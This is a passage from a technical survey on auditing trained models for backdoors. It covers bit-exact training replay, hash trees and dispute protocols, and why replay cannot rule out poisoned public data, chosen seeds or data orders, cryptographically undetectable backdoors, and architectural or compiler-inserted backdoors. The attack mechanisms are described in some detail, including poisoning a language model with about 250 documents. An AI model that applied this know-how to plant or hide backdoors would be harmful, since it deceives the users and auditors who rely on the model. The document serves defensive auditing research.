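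But a weak backdoor isn't the same as a backdoor from a few poisoned examples. The attack in that experiment also changed the training procedure so that the network would represent triggered and ordinary images similarly. That change could have moved the model away from the honestly trained ones whether or not the backdoor worked. Jia and colleagues didn't test how the distance depends on the number of poisoned examples, and Choi and colleagues didn't test additions small enough to confirm their concern.

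Other studies fill only part of this gap. *PoTS* (2025) compares a language model with an auditor's copy at the same training steps and sets its threshold from the variation among honest runs. In its tests, 10% to 75% of each batch was poisoned. *SciCheck* (2026) replays ten 50-step segments, and its tests include training data with some labels flipped. Its networks had at most about 500,000 weights, and the flipped labels were scattered through the data, so most segments probably contained some.

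*Training Witnesses* (2026) reports the strongest result. Its system checked only 1% of the training updates, yet it detected secretly added, removed or replaced data almost every time when the amount was large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack. This is consistent with the sampling limit, because if poisoned data affects 300 updates, a random 1% check has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It would find a change to a single update only 1% of the time. The checks take place during training, so they can't help with a model that a publisher has already finished.

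An auditor can measure the detection limit directly for a finished model with saved checkpoints. Starting from one of the publisher's checkpoints, the auditor replays a segment honestly several times, then repeats it in separate runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 poisoned examples mixed in. If the model trained with 100 poisoned examples falls within the range of the honest replays, passing that segment doesn't rule out an attack of that size.

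## Replaying training bit for bit

A replay needs a tolerance only because computers round the same calculations differently. If the publisher and the auditor can make every calculation match to the last bit, the tolerance can be zero, and a single poisoned example in a replayed segment causes a mismatch.

Exact replay also simplifies the comparison. The auditor no longer needs a model distance, a reference pool or a threshold, and only has to check whether one honest replay produces exactly the publisher's next checkpoint. Both sides can compare hashes instead of weights, and a hash from the standard SHA-256 function takes up 32 bytes however large the model is. Exact matching also stops small shifts from adding up over many segments, as they can with a tolerance, because no shift passes in any segment that the auditor replays.

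The hash should cover more than the weights. If a model stores its weights in the low-precision BF16 format, a poisoned example might change them by so little that they all round back to the same values. The optimiser's state, which is usually stored at higher precision, would probably still differ. For Open-1B, each step's hash covers the data, the gradients, the optimiser's state and the weights.

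### Finding the first disputed step

A long run can produce tens of thousands of hashes. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines them into one. The publisher joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \circ h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \circ h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \circ h_{34})$$

This continues until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any checkpoint changes the root.

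Suppose the publisher and the auditor each build a hash tree over eight checkpoints, and the roots differ. They first compare the hash covering checkpoints 1 to 4. It matches, so the first difference is among checkpoints 5 to 8. The hash covering checkpoints 5 and 6 differs, but the hash of checkpoint 5 matches, so the runs first diverged between checkpoints 5 and 6. This binary search takes three comparisons below the root. A search over Open-1B's 80,957 steps would take at most 17.

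The search matters most when the two sides disagree about who made the mistake. In the scheme from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a client can take the result to a judge who has only enough computing power to replay a short piece of training, such as one epoch. The judge replays the disputed piece and checks whose hash is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit, and an auditor can't win just by claiming that the final weights are wrong. The search saves work for the judge but not for the auditor, who has to repeat the whole run to build the second tree.

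### Logging the rounding decisions

This method fails if honest trainers get different bits when they run the same training on different machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* addressed this in 2024 by having the trainer record how some numbers were rounded. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last few bits of the 64-bit format, so rounding usually removes them.

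Rounding fails to make the two machines' results match when a number lies almost halfway between two possible rounded values. In a simplified example where both machines round to whole numbers, the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor's gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. If the trainer logged that it rounded down, the auditor can round down too.

The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.9999 and the auditor's computes 3.0001, normal rounding gives 3 on both, but copying the trainer's "up" would turn 3.0001 into 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for numbers near the halfway point and marks the rest to be ignored.

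The researchers tested this on NVIDIA A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from random weights and fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 117 million weights on Shakespeare. Every pairing of trainer and auditor GPUs gave identical weights, whereas rounding to 32 bits without the log did not.

Logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage was a bigger problem:

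| Log for one training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One decision per byte | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Five decisions per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Five per byte, then compressed | 91 to 96 MB | 18 to 20 MB |

The ResNet-50 run had about 78,200 steps, so its full log would take up roughly 7 terabytes. Nearly all of it is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step. But the trainer doesn't know in advance which numbers will differ on the auditor's GPU.

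The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. If 25 numbers in a step are close enough to the halfway point, the trainer can choose among $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, combinations of rounding decisions. The researchers argue that a trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every combination still uses the declared data and recipe. They leave a full analysis of this attack to future work.

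### Fixing the order of operations

Another solution is to make every machine add numbers in the same order, so no log is needed. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum that doesn't depend on the other entries, so RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once. Within each entry, it adds the terms one by one, from first to last.

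This gives up the speed of adding numbers in pairs. The loss depends heavily on the model and the GPU:

| Task | Extra time on a T4 | Extra time on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | 258% | 312% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion weights) | 374% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model (8 billion weights) | not tested | 126% |

Small matrices leave more of the GPU idle because they have fewer entries to work on at once. This first version of RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per run. It needed no log, which is an advantage for larger models. Arun and colleagues say that the earlier method needed 18 MB per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, but that experiment used a model with only 117 million, so the comparison understates the storage a larger model would need.

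Verde itself is a procedure for settling disputes between companies that have run the same training job. It first finds the disputed step. Hashing an 8-billion-weight model and its optimiser state takes about 15 seconds, so the companies don't hash every step. They might save 20 checkpoints, find the first interval where their hashes differ, rerun that interval with 20 more checkpoints, and so on. With $N$ checkpoints per round, each company repeats at most this share of the original run:

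$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

For $N = 20$, this is about 5%.

Verde then narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a single matrix multiplication. Each company lists the operations in order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and a referee finds the first entry where the lists differ. If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's published design. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation they agreed on. The referee repeats the operation only if the inputs match and the outputs don't, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

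The referee will reach the right result if at least one company is honest, but will accept a wrong one if they all cheat. An auditor who replays the training on trusted machines avoids this problem by being the honest participant.

Everyone who wrote Open-1B works at Gensyn, as does nearly everyone who wrote Verde. According to a page on its website, also titled *Verde*, Gensyn runs a market in computing power where suppliers can offer anything from a data centre to a MacBook. The market needs a way to check the work of suppliers that customers don't trust, so Gensyn has a commercial interest in showing that this technology works.

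### How Open-1B made a large run replayable

Open-1B extended this approach to a run on many GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues trained the 1.61-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines for 27.8 days. They released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and a program for replaying steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

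To replay a step on one machine, the auditor needs the same training examples in the same order, however many GPUs the original cluster used. Donaghy and colleagues therefore arranged all the text into a single numbered series of sequences, which depends only on the data files and the seed, 42. With $R$ GPUs, GPU number $r$ processes sequence $m$ if

$$m \bmod R = r$$

Changing $R$ changes which GPU processes each sequence but not which sequences belong to each step. The random numbers also don't depend on how a GPU divides up its work, because the generator calculates the $i$th number directly from the seed and $i$.

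The order in which the GPUs combine their gradients must also stay the same. In the main phase of training, each GPU processed six small batches per step and added up their gradients. The eight GPUs in each machine then combined their totals in numerical order. Finally, the six machines combined theirs in this order:

$$\big((g_1 + g_2) + (g_3 + g_4)\big) + (g_5 + g_6)$$

An auditor with one machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the original run. For the final division, an ordinary processor divides by six directly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of one sixth. The two methods can differ in the last bit, so Open-1B's software always multiplies.

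### What exact training cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with a well-optimised PyTorch version of the same model. These speeds don't include hashing:

| H100 GPUs | PyTorch, tokens per second | Open-1B, tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 16 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 32 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 48 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

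The slowdown shrinks partly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more as the number of GPUs grew. Hashing added about 6 seconds per step. With hashing, Open-1B processed 169,400 tokens per second on 48 GPUs, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. At PyTorch's speed, the same 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days.

Donaghy and colleagues gave up some precision to reduce the slowdown. On one machine, the reproducible version in BF16 was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch, so they did most of the matrix multiplication with 8-bit integers. By the end of training, the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a BF16 model in PyTorch. Slower training also limited how much text they could use. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, which had trained on ten times as much text.

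Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs. But a publisher training a much larger model is unlikely to accept even a twofold slowdown just to make an audit possible.

### Who replays 80,957 steps?

Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each check individual steps. They don't report how long a step takes to replay on ordinary hardware, or how much of the run auditors have checked so far.

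In their speed measurements, eight H100 GPUs processed 42,100 tokens per second, so one would process roughly 5,260. At that speed, a step in the main phase, which has 4.72 million tokens, would take about 15 minutes. The whole run would take about 880 days on one H100 and much longer on a home computer.

Because the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, an auditor who wants to check step 12,350 has to replay the training from step 12,300. It makes more sense to check the whole block of 100 steps, which would take one H100 about 25 hours in the main phase and about 50 in the last phase, when the batches are twice as large. The run has about 810 such blocks, so 810 auditors with one H100 each could check all of it in about two days.

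The 810 auditors would have to divide up the blocks, though, because if each picked one at random, about 37% of the blocks would remain unchecked. As with approximate replays, an altered step goes undetected if nobody replays it. A main-phase step contains 1,152 sequences, so an attacker could fit a few hundred poisoned documents into one step, although it's unclear whether the backdoor would persist through thousands of further steps.

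When somebody does replay a step, the result is much more informative than a comparison with a tolerance. For example, step 247 doesn't fit the published skipping rule. An auditor could replay training from the checkpoint at step 200 and find out in less than a day, on one H100, whether the released code produces the published hash.

The auditor must also trust the replay software. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so an auditor who uses it relies on the publisher's library. Someone could write a separate version that follows the same ordering and rounding rules, and matching hashes from it would be stronger evidence.

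### Cheaper ways to get the same bits

Exact replay takes much less time if the auditor can use the same type of GPU as the publisher. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that deterministic settings added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. The auditor would also need the same software versions and arrangement of GPUs. Some arrangements are harder to make deterministic. When several GPUs share each matrix multiplication, the deterministic settings can reduce the speed of communication between them by 64% to 89%.

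Fixing the order of additions may not be enough for very short number formats, because GPUs from different manufacturers can round the intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making most sums exact. If no addition involves rounding, every order gives the same result.

Their method works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is a multiple of 0.5, up to 6, times a scale shared by a block of 32 numbers. Measured in suitable units, the numbers being multiplied are all integers, $a_k$ and $b_k$. The usual 32-bit format can hold integers of up to 24 bits exactly, so no partial sum needs rounding if

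$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

If all the blocks have the same scale, each integer is at most 12, so a sum of 4,096 products is at most $4{,}096 \times 12 \times 12 = 589{,}824$, far below $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million). The limit becomes a problem when the scales differ widely. CertiSum uses quick upper bounds to check whether a sum is safe, and recalculates the sum exactly if the bounds can't confirm that it is. On one collection of educational web pages, 99.2% of the sums needed no more than 24 bits.

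Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. The losses matched exactly at every step, as did the final weights and optimiser states. With ordinary 4-bit training, the losses on the two makes of GPU typically differed by about 1%, and by as much as 20% at one step. In another experiment, on AMD GPUs, they changed the number of GPUs and how the work was divided among them several times during a run, without changing the result.

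CertiSum increased the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs, and by up to 77.3% for smaller ones. For larger inputs, it still ran at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training because 4-bit arithmetic is so quick. CertiSum therefore looks far more practical than Open-1B's software, but the evidence comes from short runs on at most four GPUs. The 200 steps covered about 820,000 tokens in total, while Open-1B processed several million in each step.

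Badash and colleagues' Hawkeye instead leaves the publisher's training unchanged and imitates the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA publishes only some of the details of how its GPUs multiply matrices, so the team worked out the rest by testing specially chosen inputs. For example, they added a large number, its negative and some very small numbers. If the small numbers disappeared from the result, the GPU must have added them to one of the large numbers before the two large numbers cancelled.

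NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs add 16 products in two groups of eight, while the newer Hopper GPUs add all 16 together and keep one more bit. A simulator built on these rules matched the GPUs' results exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

Hawkeye adds no overhead to training, but the audit is extremely slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, one step of a run like Open-1B's would take roughly 200 days. A simulator that ran on GPUs would be faster, but Badash and colleagues haven't built one. They also haven't used Hawkeye to reproduce a complete model, which would require the exact details of other operations, such as attention.

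### Proofs that need no replay

In principle, a publisher could provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the training followed the declared procedure without revealing the data or the weights. At present this costs far too much for a full training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for a 13-billion-weight model, and an estimate that proving a large run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* reports that, for a small image network, a proof took 22 minutes per step, while the method with logged rounding took 6 seconds for training and auditing together. Existing proofs also use simplified arithmetic, so they don't prove exactly what the GPU calculated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would check the real arithmetic and add about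 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years.

### What the publisher has to prepare

To make a whole run exactly replayable, the publisher has to plan the audit before training starts. The software must control the order of operations or record the rounding decisions, and the publisher must save the data order, the seeds, the optimiser's state and hashes taken at regular intervals. If the publisher starts doing this halfway through, only the rest of the run can be replayed exactly.

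Every later stage of training must also be reproducible bit for bit. Open-1B is a base model, and if someone fine-tuned it with ordinary software, auditors couldn't reproduce the resulting checkpoint exactly, even if they had verified every step of the original run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replay exactly, because the replay has to reproduce the answers that the model learns from as well as its weight updates. Rhyner and colleagues had a Qwen model answer 32 questions one at a time, then again in batches of four. With standard deterministic settings in BF16, three answers changed. When they also spread the model over four GPUs, seven changed. With CertiSum, all 32 stayed the same.

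Most older checkpoints can't be checked by exact replay. PyTorch's ResNet-50 download, for example, comes without the hashes, data order or intermediate checkpoints that a replay needs. If its training used operations that add numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish, that order is lost, and even the publisher couldn't repeat the run exactly. PyTorch could train a replacement with reproducible software, but the new model would have different weights, and verifying it would provide no evidence about the old file.

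## What a matching run cannot rule out

If an exact replay ends in the published weights, the auditor knows that the declared data, code and random choices produce those weights. A backdoor may still come from one of these inputs, in which case the reference model has it too and no comparison between the two models will reveal it. To find such a backdoor, the auditor has to replace that input, which makes the reference run a less exact copy of the publisher's.

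### Poisoned public data

The publisher may not know that the dataset is poisoned. Language models learn from text from the public web, where almost anyone can post. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

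Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but not from 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues trained each configuration with three seeds, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor each time. An auditor who retrains on the same data therefore can't avoid the backdoor by changing the seed. If the auditor trained 19 reference models on that data, all 19 would be backdoored, and the suspect model would look normal among them.

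The auditor can instead change the data. Open-1B, for example, was trained on four public text collections, so an auditor could train reference models that each leave out one collection and look for behaviour that disappears. But a model trained without one collection also differs in ordinary ways, so a threshold from runs on the full dataset no longer applies. The auditor has to measure how much models change when a harmless collection is missing. Testing a particular suspicious input on all the models is easier than interpreting their overall distances.

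An auditor could also split the training data at random into thirds and train a reference model on each. Each third would contain about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor. Nobody seems to have tested this as an audit, and an attacker could respond by planting 750, so that each third contained about 250. The reference models would also be weaker than the suspect because they would be trained on only a third as much data.

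### Clean data that activates the poison

Removing data can also give misleading results. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once similar clean examples are added.

In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German. They trained another fresh copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered 72.0% of questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none otherwise. None of the lists contained a German word, so an auditor who read all 105,000 would have found nothing odd.

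The effect also appeared in other tasks:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like a person from the 19th century, after training on old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Labelling a handwritten 5, 6, 8 or 9 with a white patch as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Suppose a model attributes an amount $a$ of the behaviour to the task and an amount $b$ to the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data determines only the total:

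$$a + b = 1$$

Without further evidence, training tends to link the behaviour to the task, so the behaviour doesn't appear when the user asks about something else. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which implies that the task's coefficient is $a = 0$. The trigger's coefficient must then be $b = 1$, so the trigger controls the behaviour. The researchers show that a basic regression model behaves this way, but they offer this only as a possible explanation for large networks.

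An auditor who trains a small test model on each source separately could therefore wrongly clear the poisoned one. If the auditor leaves out one source at a time, the backdoor may disappear when a clean list is removed as well as when a poisoned one is, so its disappearance doesn't show which source is to blame. The auditor should check which source contains the trigger.

Fine-tuning a different base model on the same data may help with cases like the number lists. Earlier research, which Clarke and colleagues cite, found that this hidden kind of transfer happens only when the model that generates the data and the model trained on it start from the same weights. But with a different base, the hidden units no longer correspond, so the auditor can't compare weights directly. Changing the base also wouldn't help with the bird names or the digits, because no model generated those poisoned examples.

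### Chosen data orders and seeds

A publisher can plant a backdoor with clean data too. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) chose batches of ordinary, correctly labelled images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned images. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, with a flag-like pattern as the trigger, the attack success rate averaged 91% at best, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoning. It fell to 68% at best when the attacker couldn't see the model during training. With a trigger of nine white lines that altered the picture just as much, the success rate averaged 34% at best, against about 11% for a clean model.

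A replay that follows the publisher's list of batches would reproduce this backdoor exactly. But the attack repeats some images and omits others, so the auditor can catch it by checking that every image appears once per epoch.

Requiring the order to come from a seed and a standard shuffling routine is safer still. The 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 can be arranged in more than $10^{213{,}000}$ ways, but a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion of them. The publisher can still try several seeds and keep a convenient one. Even the scheme by Choi and colleagues, which derives the seed from the dataset, lets the developer choose a 32-bit number to allow for multiple experiments.

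The original training run and the auditor's reference runs may also share the software that generates random numbers. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) points out that an attacker could tamper with a library in the software supply chain. It cites an attack through random augmentation that makes a model mislabel chosen inputs while preserving its accuracy. If the auditor installs the same library, the reference runs will be compromised in the same way. The auditor can guard against this by running a second, independent implementation of the declared generator. It should produce the same numbers from the same seed, so the runs remain comparable.

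Checking that the starting weights look random is less reliable. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes attacks that alter the starting weights but preserve their statistics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in proof-of-learning examines only the distribution of each layer's weights, so it would probably miss them.

### Randomness crafted to be undetectable

For some models, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect a backdoor hidden in the random numbers. The first such result is in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. It concerns a simple network that answers yes or no:

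$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret vector $v$, so that every $g_i \cdot v$ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding $v$ to an input then moves each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

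$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x+v) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer flips. Anyone who knows $v$ can reverse the network's answer on any input. For an input with $d$ coordinates, $v$ changes only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ can be any positive constant.

The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even if it is given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

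If the auditor replays the training with the publisher's random numbers, the result will match. Retraining with fresh random numbers gives a clean reference pool, but comparing the suspect model with that pool can't expose the backdoor, because the theorem rules out any efficient distance test that flags backdoored networks noticeably more often than honest ones. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore catch about 5% of these backdoors.

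The theorem covers only models with one hidden layer that stays random, whereas most networks in use train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks under a different assumption. They leave open whether backdoors of this kind could survive further training by gradient descent.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also question how much the secret helps an attacker. They report that in the cosine network, someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those found with it.

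Their own result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$.
- In the remaining layers, a small change in the input can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixels of an image file.

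This is also a different kind of backdoor, in which the trainer knows a vector that, when added to any input, produces a very different input with almost the same output. An attacker could use this to make a forbidden item look like a permitted one. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer knows the vector because it built the first layer around it.

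The malicious trainer changes only how it draws the first layer, and otherwise uses the declared data and training procedure. The distributions of honest and backdoored networks then differ by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit applies to every test, however much computing power the auditor has.

Other extensions cover more ordinary models but give weaker guarantees. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edit the final layers of trained image classifiers, including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the edited model from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. A reference pool consists of models without that noise, so the proof doesn't show that a pool comparison must fail.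 An exact replay would expose the edit, because honest training wouldn't produce those weights. Choudhary and colleagues also mention work by Kalavasis and others that covers arbitrary networks and language models but relies on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

These proofs are about attackers who construct the weights or the random numbers, and may not apply to poisoned data. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a model can acquire a backdoor from poisoned data only if it can learn to recognise the trigger. A trigger that the model can learn can in principle be reconstructed from the weights.

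### Choosing the seed together

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several parties generate them jointly. A joint procedure could work like this:

1. Before training, the publisher chooses a secret number $s_1$ and publishes a hash of it, along with hashes of the dataset and the code.
2. The auditor then announces a second number, $s_2$. A public lottery draw could supply it instead.
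3. The publisher reveals $s_1$, and everyone checks it against the hash.
4. Both sides calculate the seed, $s = H(s_1 \circ s_2)$, by hashing the two numbers together.

The publisher has to commit to $s_1$ before seeing $s_2$, and the auditor has to choose $s_2$ without knowing $s_1$, so neither can steer the result. The publisher should also register every run it starts. Otherwise it could abandon runs until it got a seed it liked.

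The auditor then has to check that the publisher used the seed. This is easy for the networks in these theorems because training never changes the random layer, so the auditor can recompute it from the seed and compare it with the published file. If training changes every layer, the auditor can compare the starting weights with the first checkpoint, but needs an exact replay to confirm that training from those weights produced the final model.

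It is too late to do this for a model that already exists. The auditor can train a new model with a fresh seed, but the two models will then differ because of training noise, so the comparison is again statistical. If there is serious doubt about the publisher's seed, the simplest solution may be to use the auditor's model instead.

### Backdoors in the architecture

A reference run normally uses the publisher's code to define the network. In 2023, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that this code can contain a backdoor that doesn't depend on the weights. They connected the input image to a late layer through a small detector with no trainable parts. The detector outputs almost nothing until a tiny checkerboard appears in the image, then overwhelms the layer with large values.

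They compared this backdoor with one from poisoned data and one from hand-edited weights. Each time, they discarded the attacker's weights and retrained the network from scratch on a different dataset, of faces. The other two backdoors disappeared completely. The architectural one remained, and the checkerboard cut accuracy to about an eighth, the level of random guessing. In one set of examples, the network identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. Retraining with a new seed or dataset therefore doesn't remove an architectural backdoor, and every model in a reference pool would respond to the trigger as the suspect does.

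The auditor has to examine the code, but reviewers can easily miss this kind of backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 people compared clean and backdoored versions of two models' code. For one of the models, eight preferred the backdoored version, and nobody raised a security concern about either. After a warning that there might be a backdoor, one person found it in one of the models and nobody found it in the other. Several people flagged harmless code instead.

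Software tools can make the search easier. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that the backdoor needs a fairly direct path from the input to the output, so a tool could list all such paths or look for components whose output barely varies. They warn that this would be harder in networks designed by automated search, which often have irregular connections.

The auditor can also reimplement the architecture from its published description or take it from a trusted library. Because the detector has no weights of its own, the publisher's checkpoint may load into the clean version unchanged. The auditor can then run the same weights in both versions and compare the outputs. Any difference must come from the code, but the detector will cause one only on inputs that activate it. Harmless implementation differences can also change the outputs, as with the two versions of ResNet-50 that downsample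 in different places. The auditor has to resolve these first, or they will look like tampering.

### Changes after the audited checkpoint

An audit covers one file, but users may be running a different one. Somebody may have edited the weights after the audit, which doesn't require the training data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors by changing the weights of finished networks directly. Their attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on four datasets and lowered accuracy by only about 4%. They doubt that any inspection of the weights could catch every such edit, and recommend that trainers supply a cryptographic proof of honest training. If the auditor has already checked the original file, comparing hashes is enough to detect any later change.

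Compiling a model converts it into a program that runs quickly on particular hardware. The compiled file has a different hash even if nobody has tampered with it, which makes hashes harder to use. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) inserted a backdoor during compilation. The backdoor wasn't in the data, architecture or trained weights, so even a perfect replay of the training would have missed it. They conclude that users need to know the origin of every stage, including the compiler.

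Even a standard compiler that hasn't been tampered with can activate a backdoor by slightly changing a model's arithmetic. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models specially prepared to behave normally until they are compiled. In tests with six models and three compilers, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after compilation, and ordinary inputs gave the same results as before. An auditor who compared only the uncompiled models' behaviour would find nothing wrong.

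The auditor should compile the audited checkpoint independently, with the same compiler version and settings, and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the deployed file. This works only if compilation is reproducible. To check for a corrupted compiler, the auditor can use a second one, but the two compiled models will round differently, so their outputs will match only approximately. When comparing the suspect with a reference pool, the auditor should compile the reference models in the same way, so that the ordinary effects of compilation cancel out.

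If the model runs on a company's servers, the auditor may be able to send it questions but not inspect the file. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can use digital signatures to give any model a backdoor that responds only to inputs signed with a secret key. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The company could also publish the hash of an audited file and run something else, so the auditor needs access to the servers to check which file they load and what other code handles the inputs.

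## From a mismatch to a finding

A model that fails the comparison with the reference pool is still more likely to be clean than backdoored, unless backdoors are common. When Berta and colleagues tested ordinarily trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, their method classified about 93% of them correctly. Suppose a test is right 93% of the time on both clean and backdoored models, and 1% of published models have a backdoor. Out of 10,000 models:

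| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Clean | 693 | 9,207 | 9,900 |
| Total | 786 | 9,214 | 10,000 |

Only 93 of the 786 flagged models have a backdoor, which is about 12%. As a formula:

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.93 \times 0.01}{0.93 \times 0.01 + 0.07 \times 0.99} \approx 0.118$$

The 1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If 10% of models had a backdoor, about 60% of flagged models would have one. If only 0.1% of models had a backdoor, 1.3% of flagged models would.

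If the two tests made independent mistakes, each flag would multiply the odds of a backdoor by $0.93/0.07 \approx 13.3$, and two flags would raise the probability from 1% to 64%. But detectors tend to make mistakes on the same models. Reese and colleagues compared each team's best detector in 12 rounds of the TrojAI contests. In nine rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, these were often models with unusually strong adversarial training, so an honest choice of training recipe may have contributed to the false alarms.

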